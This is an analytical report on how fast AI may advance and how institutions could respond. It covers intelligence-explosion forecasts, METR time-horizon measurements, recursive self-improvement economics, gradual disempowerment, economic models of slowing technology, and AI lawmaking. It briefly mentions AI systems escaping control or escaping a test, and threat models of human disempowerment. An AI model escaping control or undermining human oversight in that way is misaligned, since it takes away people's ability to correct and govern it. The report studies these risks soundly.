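User surveys and incident reports help a government only if society changes slowly enough for officials to act on them. People who agree about what current AI models can do still disagree about whether change will be that slow. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a survey in which AI researchers judged the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, each advance will speed up the next, and progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument a 41 to 60 percent chance of being broadly correct, and that answer had hardly changed since 2016.

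### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade unless the world agrees to slow down. They start by comparing human research effort, which grows by about 4 percent a year, with the amount of thinking AI systems can do, which grows about 25-fold a year. The second rate is so high because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls roughly tenfold a year, while the computing available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04 for the same number.

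AI's growth makes little difference to science while AI does only a small part of the work. That changes once AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within two decades and perhaps well within one. If people and AI each contribute 100 units of effort in the year they reach parity, and AI's contribution then grows only fivefold a year, two years later AI will contribute 2,500 units and people 108.

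Fivefold growth is their conservative case, in which power shortages have already stopped training runs from getting bigger.

| Growth per year | Early 2025 | Conservative case after parity | Aggressive case after parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used for training | 4.5x | None | 2x |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3x | 2.5x | 5x |
| Computing used to run models | 2.5x | 2x | 2.5x |
| AI research effort | At least 25x | 5x | 25x |

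More research does not bring proportionally more progress, so they use a formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α · S^0.75 · A^−2.4

Here S is total research effort, A is the level technology has already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, so doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 68 percent. The exponent −2.4 accounts for discoveries getting harder. Each time the level of technology doubles, the same effort produces less than a fifth of the previous growth rate. To make progress ten times faster for a decade, research effort would first have to rise about 21-fold, then grow by 40 percent a year to offset the increasing difficulty, for a total increase of about 620-fold. In the conservative case, research effort rises by a factor of ten million, which under this formula produces more than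 three hundred years of ordinary progress.

One objection is that research also needs physical experiments, such as drug trials, which thinking cannot replace. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly while other fields waited, and that with so much thinking available, scientists would choose and analyse each experiment far better. They calculate that there would be plenty of research effort to spare even if physical limits multiplied the amount required by ten. But a footnote describes a less favourable formula, in which extra researchers gradually run out of useful work while they wait for experiments. Under that formula, the same ten-million-fold increase only just makes progress ten times faster, even before allowing for discoveries getting harder. The conclusion therefore depends on how much experiments slow research, which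 is hard to know in advance.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that human deliberation would not speed up along with technology. If the events of the twentieth century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Institutions also have fixed schedules. American drug regulators must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and a key meeting on the first covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results.

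A tenfold speed-up would make the timing condition harder to meet. It would shrink a 15-year window for response to 18 months, so an institution that takes 10 years to respond would have to act almost seven times faster. AI advisers might help officials recognise problems and draft rules, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect legislatures and courts to remain limited by how fast people can think and meet. They conclude that some institutions, such as rules on property in space or the rights of digital minds, need to be designed before the acceleration starts.

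### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the same kind of change to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they use "normal" to mean that AI will remain a tool that people can control and will spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

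The argument in *AI as Normal Technology* depends on separating stages that people often treat as one. Narayanan's slides on the paper illustrate them with software. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves. In the last stage, people and organisations change how they work to suit the technology, for example by expecting custom software for each user. A laboratory can improve its models within months, but a product has to be reliable, and a hospital that adopts it has to retrain staff, reassign responsibility and satisfy insurers.

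Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity. Owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The big savings came only after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor see similar delays with AI wherever mistakes could do serious harm. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also note that by August 2024 about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most a few percent of working hours.

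If this is right, institutions regain most of their time to act, since officials can observe early adopters and correct the rules, much as Parliament did with the mills. Harms that need few users, such as an attack on a computer network, are an exception.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but objects that this doesn't put AI in the same class as past technologies. Steam engines also spread slowly, but they couldn't design better steam engines. The explosion argument also needs much less diffusion than it may seem, because AI only has to spread through a handful of AI companies, whose staff are eager to use it, before it can speed up its own development. The resulting inventions would still have to get through hospitals and planning offices, though a new weapon might not.

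Both camps later narrowed the dispute. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. They agreed that AI had been a normal technology so far, but that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about whether that was about to happen.

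### Measuring capability in hours

The most widely cited evidence for rapid progress comes from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), METR timed skilled people on 170 tasks in fields such as programming and cybersecurity, then gave the tasks to 13 models released since 2019. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. GPT-2, from 2019, failed every task that took people more than a minute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months. If that trend continued, it would reach a month of human work between late 2028 and early 2031.

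The doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. On the revised set of tasks that METR published in January 2026, it was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At the slowest of these rates, a horizon of 16 hours would grow to 58 hours in a year, or about a week and a half of full-time work. At the fastest, it would reach 275 hours, or nearly seven weeks. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had recently used a much larger share of their computing to let models practise tasks by trial and error, and that share cannot keep growing as fast once it is large.

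Horizons also depend on how much failure a user will tolerate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. An employer who wanted reliable work could therefore delegate only much shorter tasks than the headline figure implies. The test tasks are also cleaner than most real work, which involves vague instructions and other people. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that the 2025 study revealed little about when AI could replace most workers, and was even evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The article notes that language models beat people on a reading-comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks.

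By May 2026, METR estimated that the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

Other measures suggest that AI capabilities began improving faster, though the timing varies by measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past scores and tested which best predicted scores it had held back. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, mainly from models that reason through intermediate steps. But Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the result for Mythos depended on which version of the same index was used. Outside estimates on Epoch's version put the model on the existing trend, while Anthropic's version showed about six months of progress in two months, possibly because it contains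 more programming tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept nearly all of this, because a longer horizon is a property of models and their claim is about the stages after model development.

### From code to use

Evidence on those later stages looks quite different. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on an unchanged Census Bureau question. At that rate, it would take almost five more years for half of firms to use it. The share may overstate how much firms use AI, because it includes those that use it very little. It also counts a small shop as much as a large bank. But a straight-line projection may underestimate adoption over the next few years, because new technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly.

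Programming is a better test because programmers adopted AI early and can use its output immediately. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan published in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. At the highest figure, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra activity may have improved the software. But people still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to want it, and AI had evidently helped less with those jobs.

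A similar question arises inside AI companies. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. A discussion of a post by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa gives the example of a researcher who spends half her day coding and half on other work, on projects that need fixed amounts of both. Even if coding became instantaneous, she could at most complete twice as many projects, and so produce twice as much code, because the other work would then fill her whole day. An eightfold rise therefore means either that code can partly replace the other work, for example by running more experiments instead of thinking longer, or that much of the extra code is worth little, and counting lines of code cannot show which.

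### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR tried to settle this for one company, Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to training data, results from unreleased models and interviews with employees (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

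METR was confident that faster growth in training computing had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. If so, the pace without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the old one. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because speeding up one person's work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

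The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). This makes its judgement more credible but doesn't replace the redacted evidence.

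The estimate also varies with the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR cautioned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index favours tasks that are easy to check. Some acceleration at Anthropic seems likely, but a doubling is less certain than the headlines suggest.

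Faster progress with AI's help is still not the same as progress that keeps accelerating by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in staff, computing or other outside inputs. In their basic model this requires

e₁ + e₂ · e₃ > 1

Each e is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 percent. e₁ is the effect of existing algorithms on the rate at which people find further improvements. It is usually well below 1, because people find the easy improvements first. e₂ is the effect of better algorithms on a model's capability, and e₃ is the effect of a more capable model on the speed of the search for better algorithms. If e₁ is 0.3, e₂ is 0.5 and e₃ is 1, then e₁ + e₂ × e₃ is 0.8, so each round of improvement helps less than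 the last and progress slows. If e₃ rises to 2, the sum is 1.3 and progress accelerates.

I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965 and thought that one would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines. In this model, even full automation would not cause one if improvements become too hard to find, or if experiments need more computing power than the company has.

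Cunningham and colleagues estimate that self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on Epoch's capability index to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they calculate a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. If the gains compound, a model 10 points better would multiply research productivity by 2.4, short of the required factor of about 4. They stress that the calculation is rough and that the gain per point has been rising, so the requirement could be met soon.

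This is consistent with METR's finding, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout the period, even if no faster than before. A company can double its pace while its computing power grows and still slow down when that growth stops. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI code, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones, in which case both camps would be partly right.

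Many people nevertheless revised their forecasts after METR's report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He noted that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He added that the acceleration was much clearer once METR counted unreleased models. Outsiders who judged only by public releases could reasonably have missed it.

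### Losing the means to steer

Both camps assume that institutions will still be trying to serve people when they need to act. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues questioned this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that people could lose control of their societies even if AI improved slowly and no AI system ever rebelled.

Governments, markets and cultures respond to people partly because people vote, shop and complain, and partly because these institutions need them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, any of whom can stop cooperating. A firm needs workers who will stay and customers with wages to spend. If AI does the work, institutions need people less, and formal rights may lose some of their force. If a state's share of revenue from wage taxes fell from 60 percent to 10 percent, and most of the rest came from a few AI companies, its ministers would have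 much less reason to fear a general strike and much more reason to fear a dispute with those companies.

No one has to intend the result, because a firm that leaves decisions to AI may beat a more cautious rival, and an agency may hand decisions over to save money. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the losses to reinforce each other, because whoever gains economic power can use it to influence laws and public opinion. Rudolf Laine and Luke Drago, the critic of Mechanize, made a related argument the same year. They compared AI to oil, which has allowed some governments to neglect citizens whose work they did not need.

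One reply to the comparison with oil is that Norway became rich from oil but remained a democracy, because it already had strong democratic institutions. Similarly, retired people have great political influence in most rich countries, although they do little paid work. Dependence on labour is evidently not the only thing that makes institutions responsive. But Norway still taxes its workers, and pensioners live among relatives and voters whom the state does need, so neither case shows what would happen if the state needed almost nobody.

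Another reply is that AI could strengthen citizens. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer might have an AI system that reads every draft regulation and files objections on her behalf. This works if the system acts in her interest and is about as capable as those used by the people she deals with. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that firms have good reasons to keep people in charge, since a system nobody can supervise is a poor product. They also expect much of human work to become supervising AI. Kulveit's group would worry that supervisors who approve thousands of decisions a day soon approve them without looking.

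Slow change leaves time to respond, but it may also make the problem harder to notice. Each decision to delegate a task is small and usually sensible, and there may be no equivalent of the refinery deaths of the 1920s to alert anyone. In terms of the timing condition, an institution might have decades to act but gradually lose its reason to do so.

### Observations that would separate the positions

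Higher test scores will not decide the dispute, because both camps expect them. Other observations would be more informative.

| Observation | Expected if an explosion is near | Expected if AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress when growth in computing slows | Stays high or rises | Falls |
| Research gain per point of capability | Passes about 15 percent | Levels off below it |
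| Useful software released | Catches up with the amount of code | Keeps lagging |
| Fields that depend on experiments | Speed up within a few years | Change little |

Productivity would be the broadest test. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, ordinary technological progress raises productivity by about 1.25 percent a year, so a century of progress in a decade would raise it by roughly 12.5 percent a year. People would soon notice growth that fast, but it would appear only after AI had already transformed research. Earlier signs would come from inside the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. METR's experience suggests that companies will treat some of these figures as secrets, so the best early evidence may stay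 with the people who have most to gain from continuing AI development.

Testing Kulveit's argument requires different evidence. Economists could track whether wages are shrinking as a share of national income and of the tax base. A government could test its dependence on AI by having an agency work without it for a week each year and recording what the staff can no longer do.

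## Economic models of when to slow a technology, 1974–2026

Even if AI soon speeds up science as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, that alone would not justify slowing AI down, because a delay postpones benefits as well as harms and may only move a disaster to a later date. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when the benefits of waiting outweigh the harms. Their models support conflicting policies for AI, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about where the danger comes from and how people learn about it.

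### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop natural land. Suppose nobody yet knows how much a wilderness is worth. Its owner can leave it alone and build later if it turns out to be worth little, but if she builds now, she cannot restore it if it turns out to be valuable. The chance to learn more therefore adds to the value of preserving it, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average result. Economists call this added value quasi-option value.

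The same reasoning applies to a new technology. Suppose one would yield benefits worth 10 a year for the next 20 years, until something better replaces it. There is a 20 percent chance that its first year of use does irreversible harm of 300, after which people stop using it. For simplicity, a benefit counts the same whenever it arrives.

| Choice | If harmless (80%) | If harmful (20%) | Average |
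|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 200 | 10 − 300 = −290 | 102 |
| Wait a year and learn which it is | 190 | 0 | 152 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 190 | −290 | 94 |

A year's delay costs 8 on average, and the knowledge is worth 58. Delay is therefore worthwhile only if it produces knowledge or protection, though it need not produce much. A year's wait is justified if it has more than about a 14 percent chance of revealing the answer, or if engineers use it to cut the possible harm from 300 to below 260. If the answer is certain to come, it is worth waiting seven years for it but not eight.

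Delay can also do irreversible harm. If the technology is a medicine, patients who die during a year's delay will never benefit from it.

### Why a better technology might spread more slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this logic to a technology that every sector of the economy could use. In their model, the new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster occurs, some of the sectors using the new technology will be unable to switch back to the old one. The damage in those sectors is proportional to the technology's capability, because a more capable technology can do more harm when misused.

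A planner who wants the best average result should let a sector adopt the technology once

gain this year > μ · λ · η · L

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and L is the present value of everything lost if it can't. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and the planner would adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive. Collingridge's preference for reversible choices amounts to keeping η small.

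The planner learns simply by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser disasters. They set λ at 5 percent a year and η at one half. With these values, μ falls to 13 percent after ten years without a disaster, 8 percent after twenty and 3 percent after forty. Adoption should therefore begin in the safest sectors, spread slowly, and speed up once the planner is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

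The model's most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster may deserve slower adoption, because its potential future damage is greater. In the example, people discount the future by 4 percent a year. If the technology and its potential damage grow by 2.6 percent a year, the present value of the damage over all future years is about 71 times the first year's damage. If they grow by 3.8 percent, it is 500 times. The benefits also lie mostly in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses little of them. Full adoption should take about 40 years at 2.6 percent growth and almost 60 at 3.8 percent.

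With these numbers, the model implies that the safest sectors should still adopt the faster technology earlier, after about nine years compared with eighteen for the slower one, because its advantage in output builds up sooner. The dangerous sectors should then wait much longer to adopt it.

These dates deserve little weight. Much of the difference arises because 3.8 percent is so close to the 4 percent discount rate. At a 6 percent discount rate, the multiples would be 29 and 45 instead of 71 and 500. The result also reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. In those sectors, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

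Another problem with applying Acemoglu and Lensman's model to AI is that it assumes the technology improves at the same rate even if nobody uses it, so the planner can delay adoption without slowing progress. AI companies fund research partly by selling their existing products. Cunningham and colleagues include this in an extension of their own model, where higher output funds more computing and data, which improve the next AI models. If this feedback is strong, slower adoption also slows improvement. Delay then means giving up more benefits than in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, though potential damage also grows more slowly.

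### Private firms and the price of harm

Firms in the model face the same choice as the planner but bear only part of the damage, so they adopt the technology too early. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A sector like this would be among the first to adopt, although it should be among the last.

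A tax on use would correct both faults if it were set separately for each sector, at the expected damage that firms ignore. A uniform tax would delay adoption in every sector but could not change which sectors adopt first. A government that knows only roughly which uses are dangerous could instead ban the technology in those sectors until a set date and allow it in the others. The two economists call this a regulatory sandbox.

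Another option is to make firms pay for harm after it occurs. Gans finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that, in many scenarios, this liability works better than restrictions imposed in advance. But no court could collect anything after a disaster that ended civilisation, and even after a smaller one, a firm cannot pay more than it owns. In the earlier example, a firm that pays for none of the harm expects 162 from adopting at once and at most 154 from waiting, so it adopts. If it had to pay up to 50, adopting at once would be worth 152, the same as waiting and learning. Any firm with less than 50 to lose will therefore adopt at once, even though the harm would be 300.

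### The case for going faster

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) considers disasters of that kind and concludes that faster technological progress usually makes survival more likely. It starts from the premise that the world is already dangerous. Suppose existing technology carries a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe each year. If progress stopped for good, the chance of surviving 500 years would be about 8 percent, and it would keep falling towards zero. If progress instead led to safety in 100 years, the chance of surviving until then would be 61 percent. At twice the speed, it would be 78 percent.

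This helps only if society eventually becomes safe, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect that it will. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they value their lives more, so they give up more consumption for safety. Risk first rises, because a poor society accepts dangerous technologies for the income, and then falls as a rich society spends heavily on protection. Economists call the same pattern in pollution a Kuznets curve.

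In their simulation, the yearly risk is about 0.1 percent today and starts to fall about 25 years from now. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because the world skips the risk of those ten years. The gain is small, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who cares about all the generations that might follow.

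The curve turns down fast enough only if the value of extra consumption, whose rate of decline economists denote by γ, shrinks fast enough as people get richer. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to her well-being, however rich she is. When γ is above 1, her well-being has an upper limit, however much she consumes. The simulation sets γ at 1.5. If it were 1 or less, catastrophe would eventually occur even under the best policy. In an early version, Aschenbrenner also warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research runs into sharply diminishing returns.

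The assumption that governments will respond well is harder to accept. The planner in the model adjusts safety spending as soon as a new danger appears, so recognition, decision and enforcement all take no time in the timing condition. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy can overturn their result, and give an example in which safety improves on a fixed schedule, regardless of how fast technology advances. If the yearly risk is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is time, and technology grows as (1 + t) raised to the power 0.5, the chance of surviving forever is 14 percent. With a power of 0.8, it is under 1 percent, and with 1 or more it is zero. If courts and legislatures cannot speed up along with technology, their situation is closer to this example than to the simulation.

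Wealth may also fail to make people safer when countries compete. One commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, objected that fear of conquest can lead countries to spend on dangerous technology no matter how rich their people are. Dafoe's theory of military competition supports the objection.

The wealth effect may also favour caution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the same family of models to argue for taking safety more seriously relative to growth, since richer societies increasingly choose safety when the two compete. It acknowledges that getting rich sooner might still reduce the total number of dangerous years.

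### How much risk could growth justify?

Survival is not the only thing people want, so one can also ask what chance of extinction they should accept in return for much higher living standards. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a fixed risk of extinction for each year of use. It is then worth continuing as long as

yearly risk × v < yearly growth

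where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year each, so v is about 6. At a yearly risk of 1 percent the left side is 6 percent, and people should continue. At 2 percent it is 12 percent, and they should stop at once.

If they continue, they get richer and v rises. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, they should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ.

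| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", so the table shows only how much the results depend on them and on γ. With γ at 2, even infinite consumption would raise well-being only from 6 to its ceiling of 7 in the model's units, which would not justify accepting more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

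People can also disagree without misjudging the risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of only 2.5. She should want to continue at a yearly risk of 2 percent, a level at which the average American should want to stop.

Longer life raises the acceptable risk more than wealth does, because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI doubled the remaining lives of everyone now alive, from 40 years to 80, people who cared only about their own expected lifespan would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction. Jones finds that, for this reason, even people who give the future a lot of weight can accept large risks. People who think extinction is also a loss to those who would otherwise be born may accept far less risk.

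*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025) lists a later paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk. Jones's earlier figures imply a large sum. If a 40-year-old's remaining life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to her, or two and a half years of average consumption.

### Dangerous levels and dangerous steps

Jones asks how far to go with AI, but his simple model doesn't address how fast, because each unit of progress carries the same risk whether it takes a month or a decade. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, the danger from developing a technology, as opposed to state risk, the danger from having it. Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk. A new AI system that might escape control when first run poses a transition risk, and also a state risk if many people can then copy and misuse it.

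| Source of danger | Total risk if progress doubles in speed | Risk if progress stops for good |
|---|---|---|
| Having the technology | Halves | Continues at today's rate |
| Developing it, with the same risk per step at any speed | Does not change | Ends |
| Developing it, with yearly risk rising as the square of speed | Doubles | Ends |

The world contains both kinds of risk, so the safest speed is a compromise. Suppose existing technology carries a yearly risk of s, and development adds a yearly risk of d·v², where v is now the speed of development as a multiple of today's. Covering a given distance takes time proportional to 1/v, so the total risk is proportional to s/v + d·v, which is lowest when v = √(s/d). The safest speed is twice today's if existing technology is four times as risky as development at today's pace, and half today's if it is a quarter as risky.

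This calculation leaves out any policy response, but its result agrees with the newest version of the argument. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that rate may be finite when faster experimentation raises risk more than proportionally. A positive rate can still be far below the present one, so the conclusion rules out permanent stagnation but not a slowdown.

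Their result also concerns technology as a whole. Governments that consider slowing AI want to hold back one technology while others continue, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that such targeted measures may reduce risk more than any change in the overall pace. However, slowing AI may also delay vaccines and other protections that AI could help develop.

### Whether learning takes time or use

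None of the three main models gives a reason for a temporary pause followed by full speed. Houlden extended Jones's model in the forum post *'The AI Dilemma'* to ask when a pause would be best. An August 2025 correction reported that a coding error had affected the post's results and that some pauses are worthwhile after all.

The value of a pause depends largely on whether people can learn about a technology without using it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that they can, reasoning that people can recognise many misuses before a technology spreads widely. Researchers can, for example, test whether an AI model is able to break into computers without releasing it. But some effects appear only in use, such as what happens to pupils who write every essay with AI. For those effects, people learn nothing by waiting a year, as in the bottom row of the first table. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and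 Bullock argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should want governments to make radical efforts to keep their options open. Such preparation can be useful even when waiting reveals nothing about the technology.

When people can learn whether a technology is safe only by using it, a small trial may be better than either waiting or full adoption. In the first example, suppose people adopt the technology in a tenth of the economy for a year, with a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the possible harm, and learn whether it is safe. The trial is worth 147 on average, nearly as much as learning by waiting and far more than the 102 from adopting everywhere at once. But this holds only if limiting the trial also limits the harm. An engineered virus or a program that copies itself could do the full harm of 300 even if people used it in only a tenth of the economy. The trial would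 then be worth 93, slightly less than waiting a year and learning nothing.

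## Lawmaking and the pace of AI, 2000–2026

The planner in these economic models can delay a technology by deciding to. A real government needs legal authority, and if it has none, passing a law may take years. Many legal scholars doubt that legislation can keep up with AI.

### The pacing problem and its critics

In 2011 the American legal scholar Gary Marchant and two colleagues edited *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a book on the pacing problem. Marchant argued that the gap was widening because computing and genetics were advancing faster while the institutions that might govern them were slowing down. Congress was often deadlocked and tended to act only after a crisis. Federal agencies had to consult the public, analyse costs and prepare for lawsuits, so a major rule could take many years.

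Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, added a social cause on the blog Technology Liberation Front, arguing that people quickly get used to new tools and expect better ones. This presumably makes restrictions unpopular. He concluded that governments should rely less on binding "hard law" and more on "soft law", such as guidelines, codes of conduct and voluntary standards. He also thought societies would muddle through as they had before.

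Soft law is quick to write but hard to enforce. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, point out that a professional association can do little more than expel a member who breaks its ethical code, which rarely deters anyone with a lot of money at stake. Biologists did follow the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, but their grant money depended on it.

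The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses objected to the idea of a race between law and technology. Most law does not mention technology. Fraud, for example, is a crime whether the criminal uses a letter or a chatbot, so new technology usually leaves the law of fraud unchanged. Her 2007 article *Recurring Dilemmas* distinguished four problems that people lump together as "lag". The examples here are not hers.

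| Problem | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A new activity needs a rule of its own | Nobody had to report that an AI model had escaped from a test | New law |
| It is unclear how an existing rule applies | Whether copyright law lets developers train models on books | Court ruling or official guidance |
| An existing rule covers too much or too little | A right to have personal data deleted suits a database better than a trained model | Amendment |
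| A rule has lost its purpose | Britain's 1865 rule that someone walk ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle | Repeal |

A faster legislature would help with some of these problems, but courts would still have to decide how an old copyright law applies to a dispute that has already begun.

Italy's response to ChatGPT supports Bennett Moses's argument. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022. Four months later the Italian privacy regulator used a general European privacy law from 2016 to order the company to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked Italian users, changed its privacy notices and age checks, and restored access within a month. Currie and colleagues cite the ban as part of an example of the pacing problem, but four months is hard to call slow, and the regulator did not need a new law to act.

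Currie and colleagues make a stronger case against relying on general law. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook compared the new field of internet law to a "law of the horse". Courts handle horse sales and horse kicks under the ordinary law of sales and injuries, and he thought computers needed no special law either. Currie and colleagues reply that AI models are opaque even to their developers, and that the danger depends on how people use them. A chatbot built for customer service becomes much riskier once people ask it for mental health advice. Under general law, an injured person can be compensated only if a court can establish who caused the injury, and developers have little legal pressure to test a model beforehand.

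### How the EU's AI Act changed on the way

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and required testing, documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. People had to be told when they were talking to a chatbot, and the proposal placed no new duties on most other AI.

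Sorting by purpose works for a product that does one job, but a general-purpose language model has no particular job, so most of the duties would have fallen on companies that built products on it and could not inspect how its developer had trained it. National governments began drafting provisions on general-purpose AI in late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, which made the subject urgent. The final text, agreed in December 2023, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. All developers of these models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft.

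| Date | Step | Years since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 1.6 |
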